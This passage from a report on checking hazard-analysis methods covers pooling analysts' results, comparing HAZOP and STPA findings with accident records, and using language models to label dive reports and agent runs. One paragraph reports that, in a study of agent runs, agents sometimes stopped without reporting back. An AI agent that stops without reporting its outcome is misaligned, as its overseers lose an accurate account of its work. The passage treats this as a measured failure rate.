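Pooling several analysts' results can help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individuals using Net-HARMS, one of the methods in Hulme and colleagues' study, matched an expert analysis poorly, but that their pooled results matched it significantly better. If each analyst independently finds 60% of the hazards, two will find 84% between them and three will find 94%. Real analysts share some blind spots, so the gain will be smaller, and pooling also combines their false alarms. The expert analysis was partly the researchers' own work, so the scores measure agreement with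 them rather than success at predicting accidents.

### Checks against real accidents

Caseley and colleagues cite older experiments by Suokas that used accident reports. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards it could be expected to find, but only 71% of the hazards in the accident reports. The second figure is more useful to someone relying on a finished study, although accident reports are incomplete too, because some hazards may never cause an accident during a machine's working life.

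According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Google reported that two of its engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but Google made this judgement itself, and no second team applied HAZOP to the same service for comparison.

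*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes an analysis finds with the hazards people report over the system's lifetime. A robotaxi company could do this by keeping a dated copy of its worksheet and checking, after each incident, whether it contained the hazardous scenario, the wrong belief and a requirement to deal with it. If the scenario is missing, the method or the team needs to improve. If all three are there, the fault lies in the requirement or in how the engineers implemented it.

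### Language models as assistants

Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to label Sentry's dive reports. The models agreed on 264 of 387 labels (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. In every disagreement over whether a dive had failed, GPT-4o labelled the dive a failure because something had gone wrong, while Claude did not, because the mission had still succeeded. A clearer definition of "failure" might have prevented many of these disagreements.

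The researchers reviewed only the labels on which the two models disagreed. This saves a lot of work, but it misses any error that both models made. A team using this approach should also check a random sample of the labels on which the models agree.

Lia and Dipta report much higher agreement. Two language models that read complete runs matched the study's grading program on at least 95% of labels. The program's labels depend on observable events, such as an agent sending a request twice, and such events are easier to identify than causes. Some of the failures are also so rare that raw agreement is a poor test. Agents stopped without reporting back in at most 0.5% of runs, so labeling every run as free of that failure would be correct at least 99.5% of the time.

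Labelling past events is a different task from finding hazards in a new design. Carlucci and colleagues used language models for the second task but could not check the results. Testing a model on a famous accident such as Warsaw would prove little, because its training data probably included accounts of the accident. A company could instead give the model an unpublished design for which the company has incident records, then count how many of those incidents the model predicts and how many of its other suggestions the engineers consider worth adding to the worksheet.
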